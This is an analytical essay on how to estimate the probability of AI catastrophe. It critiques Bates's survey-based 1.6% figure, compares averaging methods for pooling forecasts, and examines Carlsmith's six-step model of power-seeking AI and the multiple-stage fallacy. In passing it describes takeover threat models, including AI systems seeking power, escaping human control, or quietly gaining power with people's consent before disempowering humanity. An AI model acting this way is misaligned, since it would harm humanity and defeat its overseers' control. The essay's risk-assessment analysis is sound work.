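Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay in 2022 for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, invited challenges to its views on AI. The Future Fund's central estimate was a 15% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would lead to catastrophe if anyone built it. The essay later won $25,000 from another grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

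Bates started from a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who first put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later raised it to about 10%. Because the Future Fund's question was different, Bates adapted the steps and collected new probabilities in a survey. Forty-two readers of online forums with an interest in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. In the table, an aligned system pursues the goals its makers intended.

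| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
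| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Answer to a direct question about the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The percentages for the steps are geometric means of odds. A probability of 100% has infinite odds and a probability of 0% has odds of zero, so a single answer of either kind would overwhelm the average. Bates therefore changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%. As a result, a respondent who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than one who answered 100%.

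To account for uncertainty, Bates copied the recombination method from the alien study. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was 1.6%, compared with the original 18.7%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of at least 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. In two further runs, between 35% and 40% of worlds had a risk below 3%. One run used only the experts' answers, and the other used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his work.

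The 2022 survey covered a small, self-selected group, and larger surveys have followed. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. When asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

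Other groups give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before it began, though people who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, including about 3 percentage points from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions individual estimates from effectively zero to 99%, and finds that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety ideas. These questions differ from the one Bates asked, which assumed that someone builds AGI and excluded deliberate misuse, so the answers are only loosely comparable.

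### Where the fall came from

The alien study concerned the probability that a count would be zero. Bates asked about the probability of a single event, which uncertainty affects differently. If the risk in a world is *r*, the chance of escaping catastrophe is 1 − *r*, which is a straight line instead of a convex curve, so only the average risk matters. A reader of the essay adapted the coin toss to show this. If God tosses a coin to decide whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, our probability of extinction is 18%, the same as if the risk were certainly 18%.

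Bates explained the fall by saying that low answers reduce the product more than high answers can raise it. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a 100% answer at the sixth step can't raise it again. This is true of any one chain, but it doesn't lower the arithmetic mean over all the chains. Suppose four steps have a probability of 60%, and the fifth is equally likely to be 20% or 100%. The product is then either 2.6% or 13.0%. The average is 7.8%, the same as for five steps of 60%.

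The figure dropped from 18.7% to 1.6% because Bates took the average at a different stage. Both figures are geometric means of odds. For the 18.7%, Bates averaged the answers to each step and then multiplied the six averages. For the 1.6%, the spreadsheet multiplied first and Bates then averaged the products. When a reader asked for the same comparison using arithmetic means, the drop disappeared.

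| Type of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The two arithmetic figures should agree because the spreadsheet drew each step's answer independently. A gap of 0.09 percentage points is unsurprising with only 5,000 random draws. Including uncertainty about the steps left the probability of catastrophe essentially unchanged.

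The geometric mean of odds raised the result at one stage and lowered it at the other. Many of the answers to a single step were close to 100%, and this kind of average gives great weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%. For example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an arithmetic mean of 83% but a geometric mean of odds of 99%. This raised the averages for the steps, and so their product. But most of the 5,000 products were small, and some were close to zero. The geometric mean of odds also gives great weight to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, so using it to average the products lowered the final figure.

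The two-step catastrophe, in which each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, shows the same effect on a small scale. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%. Taking the geometric mean of odds over the four possible products instead gives 12.5%, half as much, although the probability of catastrophe is still 25%.

Bates's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which exceeds 1.6% even before adding the risk from the other 95%.

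The difference mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. An estimate of 1.6% would meet that standard, while 9.65% is not far below the Future Fund's existing estimate of 15%. The alien study doesn't show whether anyone should act on a geometric mean of odds, because the drop there came from counting and not from a change of average.

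When asked directly, almost all the respondents put the risk above 1.6%. Bates compared this to the astronomers, who had also expected too much from their best guesses. But an astronomer who expects 100 civilisations and concludes that there must be at least one has made a mistake in probability, while a respondent who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe has not, though they may be wrong about AI.

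### Mixing one person's answers with another's

Even the 9.65% assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated, and Bates warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" if they are correlated. The spreadsheet took each answer from a random respondent, so an optimistic answer at one step didn't make an optimistic answer at the next more likely. But real respondents may be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. If so, mixing their answers removes a positive correlation between the steps, and including it would raise the probability of catastrophe.

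One reader proposed multiplying each person's six answers together and comparing these 42 products with the simulated ones, which mixed different people's answers. If the answers to different steps were unrelated, the two sets would have roughly the same average. Bates found an arithmetic mean of 17.3% for the respondents' own products, against 9.65% for the simulated ones. The geometric mean of odds differed less, at 2.3% against 1.6%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but mixing the answers seems to have almost halved the arithmetic mean. The 17.3% is close to the original 18.7% only by coincidence, since the original figure came from a different kind of average.

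Another reader explained the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of the six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each one 99%, so their overall risks are one in a million and about 94%. Someone who thinks that one of them is right about every step, but has no idea which, should put the probability of catastrophe at 47%. Someone who instead tosses a coin at each step to decide whose number to use could end up with any of 64 equally likely combinations. Only one of these uses Bjorn's number at all six steps, and the mean risk falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

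The choice between 47% and 2.6% depends on why Aida and Bjorn disagree. If Bjorn thinks powerful AI is hard to control, that belief probably lies behind all six of his answers. Evidence that he is wrong about the first step should then make us trust him less about the other five, and mixing the answers step by step ignores this. If their disagreements have six unrelated causes, such as different views on economics at one step and on computer security at another, mixing step by step makes more sense. But then it would be a strange coincidence that Bjorn is more pessimistic at every step.

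Bates accepted that this was the strongest argument against using the method for AI, but doubted that the dependence was large enough to overturn the conclusions. There were more correlations between the answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about how hard alignment is. Bates also counted how many of each person's answers were below 10%. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If these 19 answers had been spread at random among the 42 respondents, the expected number of people with three or more would be less than one. The actual number was three, which suggests that some respondents were optimistic in general and not only about particular steps.

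Bates estimated that the method might lower the result by about half, which seemed tolerable for an essay about uncertainties of a factor of ten or more. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that many worlds have a low risk. It is less convincing for the probability of catastrophe, because a change from 9.65% to 17.3% moves the answer from below the Future Fund's estimate to above it.

In the case of Aida and Bjorn, Bates preferred a third figure, 0.4%, which is the geometric mean of odds of their two overall estimates. The objection to 47% was that it effectively replaces Aida's one in a million with about 1%, which is several powers of ten too high. For someone placing a bet, though, that error hardly matters, because it would raise the average of the two estimates by only half a percentage point.

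A reader pointed out that forecasters estimating nuclear risk had discarded the highest and lowest of their seven forecasts before averaging, whereas Bates's method spreads extreme answers across the simulated worlds. If one of the 42 respondents gives three very low answers, at least one of those answers appears in about 7% of the worlds. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

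Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. After the trimming, answers still differed by a factor of ten or more on only one step, whether AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The headline figure had therefore relied heavily on a few very low answers. We can't tell from the survey whether these came from people with good reasons for confidence, or from people who misread a question or aren't used to giving probabilities.

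### What was the essay's main point?

In reply to these objections, Bates largely kept the central claim, which was about the shape of the distribution rather than the 1.6% figure. Many worlds have very little risk and a few have a great deal, which any average hides. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and agreed that an argument based only on a new way of averaging would be close to sophistry. Bates also withdrew a footnote that had tried to justify the geometric mean as a fair betting price.

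Bates used the example of a house to explain why the shape matters. A buyer learns that some local houses have faulty wiring, and that the new home has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. An expensive insurance policy seems wise. Then a builder says that one electrician, Smith, did all the faulty wiring. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. It now makes more sense to find out who wired the house than to buy a policy designed for a 10% risk. The buyer can then replace the wiring if Smith did it, and save the money if he didn't.

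The example supports Bates's point about the value of finding out, but it also shows why the average still matters until then. A buyer who thinks there is about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring can believe the house is probably safe and still put the chance of a fire this year at 10%. Someone could hold the same kind of view about AI.

It is less clear whether the survey shows that AI risk has this shape. One reader imagined a respondent who is sure that our survival depends on a single coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would report a 50% chance of catastrophe, though only the second is unsure which kind of world we live in. Bates's survey couldn't distinguish them because it asked for a single probability at each step. Some respondents complained that their own credence had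 two separate peaks, which one number couldn't express.

The low-risk worlds in the simulation therefore come from combining the estimates of people who disagree about each step, and they may not match any world that a respondent thinks possible. The house buyer knows what separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones and can check which applies. To learn whether AI risk is similar, a survey would have to ask each person which levels of risk they think possible, how likely each one is, and what discovery would show which is correct.

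## Which average of the possible risks should one act on?

Bates's 5,000 simulated worlds gave a risk of 1.6% or 9.65%, depending on the type of average. To choose between such figures, we have to separate two tasks that both turn a list of probabilities into a single one. The first is pooling, where someone has read several people's forecasts of the same event and wants to know what to believe. The second is betting on one's own spread, where a single person has a credence in each of several possible levels of risk and wants to know which odds to accept. There are good arguments for using the geometric mean of odds in pooling, but they don't apply to betting.

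### Pooling other people's forecasts

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has argued that the geometric mean of odds should be the default way to pool forecasts. One of his reasons is that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a low forecast gets even lower. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The probability given by the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

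This is an advantage if people with extreme forecasts tend to know more. Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. In reply, a reader simulated experts who follow the same news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and usually have more extreme forecasts, so the geometric mean of odds did better across a wide range of settings.

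In other cases the extreme forecasts deserve less trust. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds gives a more sensible 1 in 20 million. Someone else replied with an example in which ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can give the right answer in both.

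Sevilla also points to external Bayesianity, the property that a pooling method gives the same answer whether forecasts are combined before or after everyone updates on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, then see evidence that both agree should triple the odds. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% whether we pool before or after this update. The arithmetic mean gives 56% if we pool before it and 50% if we pool after. The geometric mean of odds is the only method that has this property and treats all forecasters equally. Critics answer that the forecasters should no longer count equally after the update, because the one who said 50% had more reason to expect the evidence. If we adjust the weights for this, the arithmetic mean gives 56% in either order.

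*Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related problem with the arithmetic mean. People who start with the same prior and then learn different things can update on each other's opinions as evidence. Except in trivial cases, no arithmetic mean that gives everyone some weight can match the result of that update, but geometric pooling can.

Even so, a plain average of either kind can be badly wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. In an example from Mennen's essay, two experts begin by giving a claim a 50% chance, and each independently finds evidence that counts three to one against it, so both now say 25%. Their combined evidence is nine to one against, so the right answer is 10%. If they had both begun at 10% and moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Either average gives 25% in both cases.

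Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the alien study, has a more extreme example. Ann, Ben and Cora each get one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Ann and Ben each look at their own card and say that Cora has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so Cora must have it, and her chance of winning is 100%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives exactly the right answer. Multiplying the odds is exact if two sources have independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%, so two reports of 80% become 94%. The geometric mean of odds is exact if both sources are repeating the same evidence. It is also exact if their evidence is independent but each overconfidently reports the square of the odds its evidence justifies, such as 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The arithmetic mean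 is exact if the reports describe equally likely cases and only one of them applies. For example, a claim about Cambridge might be 30% likely to be true of the English city and 80% likely to be true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the probability that the claim is true is 55%.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated bettors who divided their money between two outcomes according to the pooled probability. Misjudging how the sources were related lost these bettors far more than picking the wrong average. When the sources had independent evidence, a bettor who used the arithmetic mean ended 100 bets with about 1/478 of the wealth of one who multiplied the odds, and a bettor who used the geometric mean of odds ended with about 1/128. When only one of two cases applied, using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean cost the bettor roughly an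 eighth of their wealth, while multiplying the odds cost more than 99% of it.

### How the averages have performed

Finally, Sevilla argues that the geometric mean of odds has done better in practice. He cites a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which about 1,300 people forecast the answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A reader then tested the methods on about 850 Metaculus questions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method's score by more than these differences.

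Part of this advantage may come from forecasters' underconfidence. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, which helps when forecasts are too close to 50%, as Metaculus users' were before 2020.

Recent tests of AI forecasters have found much less difference between the averages. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,121 pairs of models on the same questions. The arithmetic mean did at least as well as both models in 66% of pairs, the geometric mean of odds in 61%, and a weighted sum, with weights fitted to a separate half of the questions, in 96%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) similarly found that methods trained to combine the forecasts of 15 models beat all the standard averages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question, and the mean scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, against 0.1182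 for a single forecast.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the Brier score of the arithmetic mean can't be worse than the average Brier score of the individual forecasts. The same argument doesn't cover the geometric mean of odds, so using that mean to improve Brier scores has to be justified with data.

We can learn little about rare catastrophes from these results. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than one who said 0.01%. But the two averages differ most in how they treat gaps like the one between 1% and 0.01%.

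### When only one forecast can be right

Ord's main objection to the geometric mean of odds concerns decisions. Suppose we can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes it worth only about 5.

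Now suppose the second expert says one in a billion. The gamble is still worth about 25 by the arithmetic mean, but it would not be worth taking by the geometric mean of odds, even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds this absurd, since one expert still thinks we have a 10% chance of winning.

Ord treats the two forecasts as rival hypotheses, one of which is right, and Sevilla agrees with him in that case. Sevilla's guide to pooling makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and recommends the arithmetic mean for them. For instance, one model of when AI will transform society might assume that such AI will come from today's methods, and another that it will come from simulated brains. Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean for hedgehogs, who reason from one big assumption, and the geometric mean of odds for foxes, who have already weighed many considerations.

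Ord and Sevilla disagree mainly about whether a typical group of experts allows for its own errors. Ord says that scientists often calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance and report that as the probability without allowing for mistakes in the model. Such a forecast is overconfident even if the scientist did the calculation carefully. Sevilla's approach makes more sense for experienced forecasters who have allowed for their own errors, though he recommends the median if a group includes badly calibrated outliers that one can't remove.

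Treating the forecasts as rival hypotheses sometimes means averaging something other than the probabilities. In another of Ord's examples, one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. It should last about 10 years if the first expert is right and about 1,000 years if the second is, so its expected lifetime is the average of the two, about 505 years. Averaging the annual risks first would give the wrong answer. Their arithmetic mean, 5.05%, implies a lifetime of only about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100.

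### Betting on one's own spread

When the spread of possible risks comes from one person's own uncertainty, the hypotheses are mutually exclusive, because only one of the possible worlds is real. By the law of total probability, the probability to bet on is then the arithmetic mean of the risks, weighted by credence, as it was for the engineer at the dam. She may well use the geometric mean of odds to combine her colleagues' estimates of the risk if the dam sits on clay, and again to combine their estimates if it sits on rock. But she should still take the arithmetic mean of the two results, weighted by her credences in clay and rock.

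A reader of Bates's essay illustrated this with coins. A fair coin decides which of two other coins to toss, one with a 99% chance of heads and the other with a 1% chance. By symmetry, the probability of heads is 50%, which is also the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the two *probabilities* of heads is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The same calculation gives 9.9% for tails, so the two add up to about 20% when they should add up to 100%.

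Bates used odds, which avoid this particular problem. Douven shows that taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to rescaling the geometric means of the two probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Here that gives 50%.

With three outcomes, however, the geometric mean of odds fails too. In an example from Mennen's essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Someone who bet at these figures would sell three tickets, each paying a dollar if its event happened, for a total of about 97 cents, and would have to pay out a dollar whatever happened. Rescaling the figures would fix the total, but it would also raise the probability of the first event from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had asked about the other two.

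Another example from the discussion of Bates's essay shows that the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad bets even with two outcomes. To win, a player needs two coins to land heads. One is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and the player considers these equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with an arithmetic mean of 25%. A casino offers a bet that pays the player $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. It breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, since

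0.20 × $80 = 0.80 × $20

With a 25% chance of winning, the player expects to gain 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5. But the geometric mean of the two possible odds of winning, 1/99 and 49/51, is about 0.0985, which is a probability of 9%. A player who acted on that figure would expect to lose about $11 and would refuse the bet. Over 1,000 such games, each with a new coin of unknown type, a player who accepted would win about 250 times and gain about $5,000.

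Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean was clearly better for the coins, but doubted that it was better for the survey, because the simulated figures might still be more like forecasts than outcomes. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. If the 5,000 products describe worlds we might live in, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. If they are forecasts, nobody made them, because the spreadsheet combined different people's answers to produce each one.

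### When does the spread matter?

Bates's more radical reply was that one should not act on any single number. In this view, acting on an average risk is like buying trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

The comparison with trousers doesn't work for a simple bet. Trousers made for 1.97 legs fit no one, but a player can use the 25% average without assuming that any possible coin gives a 25% chance of winning. If *r* is the chance of winning in a particular world, the bet's expected value is 80*r* − 20(1 − *r*) dollars, or 100*r* − 20. This is a straight line in *r*, so only the average of *r* matters, and the player should accept the bet however the possible chances are spread around that average.

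The spread matters when different worlds call for different policies. Suppose the engineer can afford either to strengthen the dam's foundations or to lower the reservoir. Strengthening the foundations would cut the risk of failure from 70% to 20% if they rest on clay, but would do nothing if they rest on rock. Lowering the reservoir would cut the risk by 15 percentage points in either case. Her overall estimate of 55% can't tell her which to choose. To compare the two, she has to apply each policy in each world:

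- Strengthening the foundations: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 45% = 35%
- Lowering the reservoir: 0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 30% = 40%

She should strengthen the foundations. Bates is right that she would lose something by discarding the distribution too early. But once she has used it, she compares the policies by their arithmetic means.

It also matters how one divides the risk into worlds. The reader who proposed the coin bets imagined a lottery that randomly selects an urn and then a ball from it, with a 10% chance overall of drawing a dangerous ball. Many pairs of urns give the same 10%. The table shows three such pairs, and what happens if we either halve the number of dangerous balls in every urn or guarantee that we get the safer urn.

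| Risk in each urn, and the chance of getting that urn | Overall risk | Risk after halving the dangerous balls | Risk with the safer urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (50% chance) or 10.1% (50% chance) | 10% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 1% (50% chance) or 19% (50% chance) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1% (90% chance) or 99.1% (10% chance) | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

The split makes an enormous difference if we can choose the urn, but none if all we can do is halve the number of dangerous balls. With the last pair of urns, the result is almost settled once we have an urn, so we can reduce the risk most by influencing which urn we get, or by finding out which one we have and refusing to draw from the dangerous one. Splitting a risk into high-risk and low-risk worlds is therefore useful for decisions only if the split corresponds to something we can learn or change.

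The same reader doubted that a survey of experts can provide such a split. Suppose three quarters of experts think it almost certain that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI, and the rest think this almost impossible. Two different disagreements could produce these same answers. The experts may disagree about a fixed technical fact, in which case efforts to make AI safer could be nearly useless, because the problem is either hopeless or already easy. Or they may agree that the answer depends on who builds the AI, since well-funded companies could easily afford to align it and others could not, and disagree only about whether such companies will be the only builders. In that case, controlling who can build it could prevent a catastrophe.

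## Does the answer depend on how the risk is divided into steps?

Suppose someone knows only that a catastrophe depends on six conditions, and gives each a 50% chance of holding, regardless of whether the others hold. Their estimate of the risk then depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires all six. If catastrophe does, its probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If survival does, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%.

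Each figure comes less from ignorance than from a strong claim about the world, either that six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe or that six must all go right to avoid one. Rewording the claim doesn't change the figure. If a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, one thing going right is enough for survival. The chance that at least one goes right is 98.4%, which again leaves 1.6% for catastrophe.

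The probability of a catastrophe is at most that of its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least that of its most likely route in a disjunctive one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* adds that both are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. If A and B each have a 50% chance, C has a 10% chance, and all three are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 32.5%.

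Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the median risk also depends on how the steps combine. Doubt about the steps lowered the median risk of the two-step catastrophe from 25% to 9%, but did not lower the mean. If survival instead requires both steps, the same doubt lowers the median chance of survival from 25% to 9%, so the median risk rises from 75% to 91%. An analyst who reports medians will therefore find that admitting uncertainty makes a catastrophe look less likely if it requires every step to go wrong, and more likely if any one failure is enough to cause it.

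### Carlsmith's six steps

The model that Bates adapted for the survey of AI risk is conjunctive. It comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

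| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
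| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low or high values for every step gave a range of about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He invited readers to replace his forecast of AI progress with their own. A reader who is now certain of the first step but keeps his other five numbers gets an overall risk of 7.9%.

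To check whether the division into steps affected the result, Carlsmith reworked the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Versions that described survival instead of catastrophe gave about 95%. This is fairly weak evidence, because he chose all the numbers himself and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in six steps. The figures also aren't quite consistent. The three-step version includes every catastrophe in the six-step version, plus some that happen without strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, against 5.1%. The gap is tiny compared with the swings in his own estimate.

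### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks estimates of this kind usually mislead. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes the mistake as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to how Silver reached it.

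Part of the complaint is that people estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver judged Trump's chances of collecting delegates using his existing view of Trump, rather than the view he would hold after watching Trump succeed at every earlier stage. The same mistake gave a probability of 25% instead of 41% for the two-step catastrophe when both steps depended on how well governments cope.

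Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 100%, and that this lets anyone make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Either figure might have sounded overconfident by itself. The problem gets worse with more stages. If an event with a 75% chance has ten stages, their probabilities must average about 97%, but someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can't put the event's chance above 35%.

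The remaining objection is that the list of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this about his own model and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Participants in a workshop on his model found a more serious gap in the fourth step, which requires $1 trillion of damage. An AI system might gain power quietly, by legal means and with people's consent, and never cause that much damage before it takes over. Because some catastrophes could skip this step, its probability shouldn't be multiplied with the others.

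Multiplying the steps is sound as long as the conditional probabilities are, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that an argument with few steps can hide this. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an error in the opposite direction, in which people who judge a whole plan at once tend to overestimate the chance that every part of it will succeed. Bates's respondents gave a higher figure when asked directly than their answers to the steps implied. Either error could explain this, or the respondents may have had other routes to the outcome in mind.

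Listing many routes to a disaster can also exaggerate the danger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same problem with routes instead of stages. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a probability of 0.1%, for a total of 2%. An estimator who is reluctant to go below 2% for any route will report a total of 40%.

### When survival needs everything to go right

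Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Carlsmith's structure is backwards for AI, because several things must all go right for us to survive. Many groups are trying to build very powerful AI, and he thinks any one of them could cause a catastrophe unless someone builds an aligned system and uses it quickly enough to remove the danger from everyone else's.

The main objection is that humanity has never dealt with a danger in this way. It survived the Cold War without a complete plan for avoiding nuclear war, and people may likewise respond to AI in ways that nobody has yet listed. Soares and his critics disagree about what happens by default. If civilisation is heading for disaster unless a particular effort succeeds, it makes sense to list what that effort requires. But if governments and companies would respond to trouble in many ways, any of which might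 work, a list of requirements makes survival look harder than it is.

An estimator who can't settle this can use both models, weighted by credence, as the engineer did with clay and rock. Take the two calculations with six conditions at 50%, and suppose she is 80% confident that catastrophe needs all six and 20% confident that survival does. Her probability of catastrophe is

0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 98.4% = 21%

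Almost all of this total comes from the disjunctive model, which she thinks is probably wrong. Raising the probability of every step in the conjunctive model from 50% to 60% would increase the total only to about 23%, but halving her credence in the disjunctive model would reduce it to 11%. Her estimate therefore depends much more on how much credence she gives each model than on the exact probabilities of the steps.

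Attempts at mixing have been modest. One group built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model and proposed comparing it in detail with a model in which survival needs several successes, but had not built the second model. The interactive version let users weigh the six steps against broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. Participants in the workshop on the model suggested giving the steps and the broader considerations equal weight. Including both makes the estimate less dependent on one list of steps, though the weights are guesses too.

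### Letting events happen in a different order

A list of steps can also leave out time. In a second essay, entered in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, Bates compared Carlsmith's model to a hurdles race with one runner, where catastrophe follows if the runner clears every hurdle. Bates argued that we should ask whether this runner finishes first. The AI runner loses if, before AI causes a catastrophe, researchers completely solve alignment or another disaster destroys civilisation.

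Bates simulated this race thousands of times, using dates and probabilities from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always come too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, so when the simulation drew dates at random from their answers, the solution sometimes came first. The probability of a catastrophe from AI that had escaped human control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates held each step's probability at its mean, so the fall came from the new structure and the timing.

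Uncertainty about dates can change the probability here because the outcome depends on which event comes first. Adding other events that could come first can only lower this catastrophe's probability or leave it unchanged, provided its own timing and the probabilities of its steps stay the same. The simulation may overstate the fall, because it counted the chance of a timely solution twice if respondents had already allowed for one when they gave their probabilities for the steps. The fall also doesn't mean humanity is a third safer, since much of the missing probability went to other disasters, such as nuclear war.

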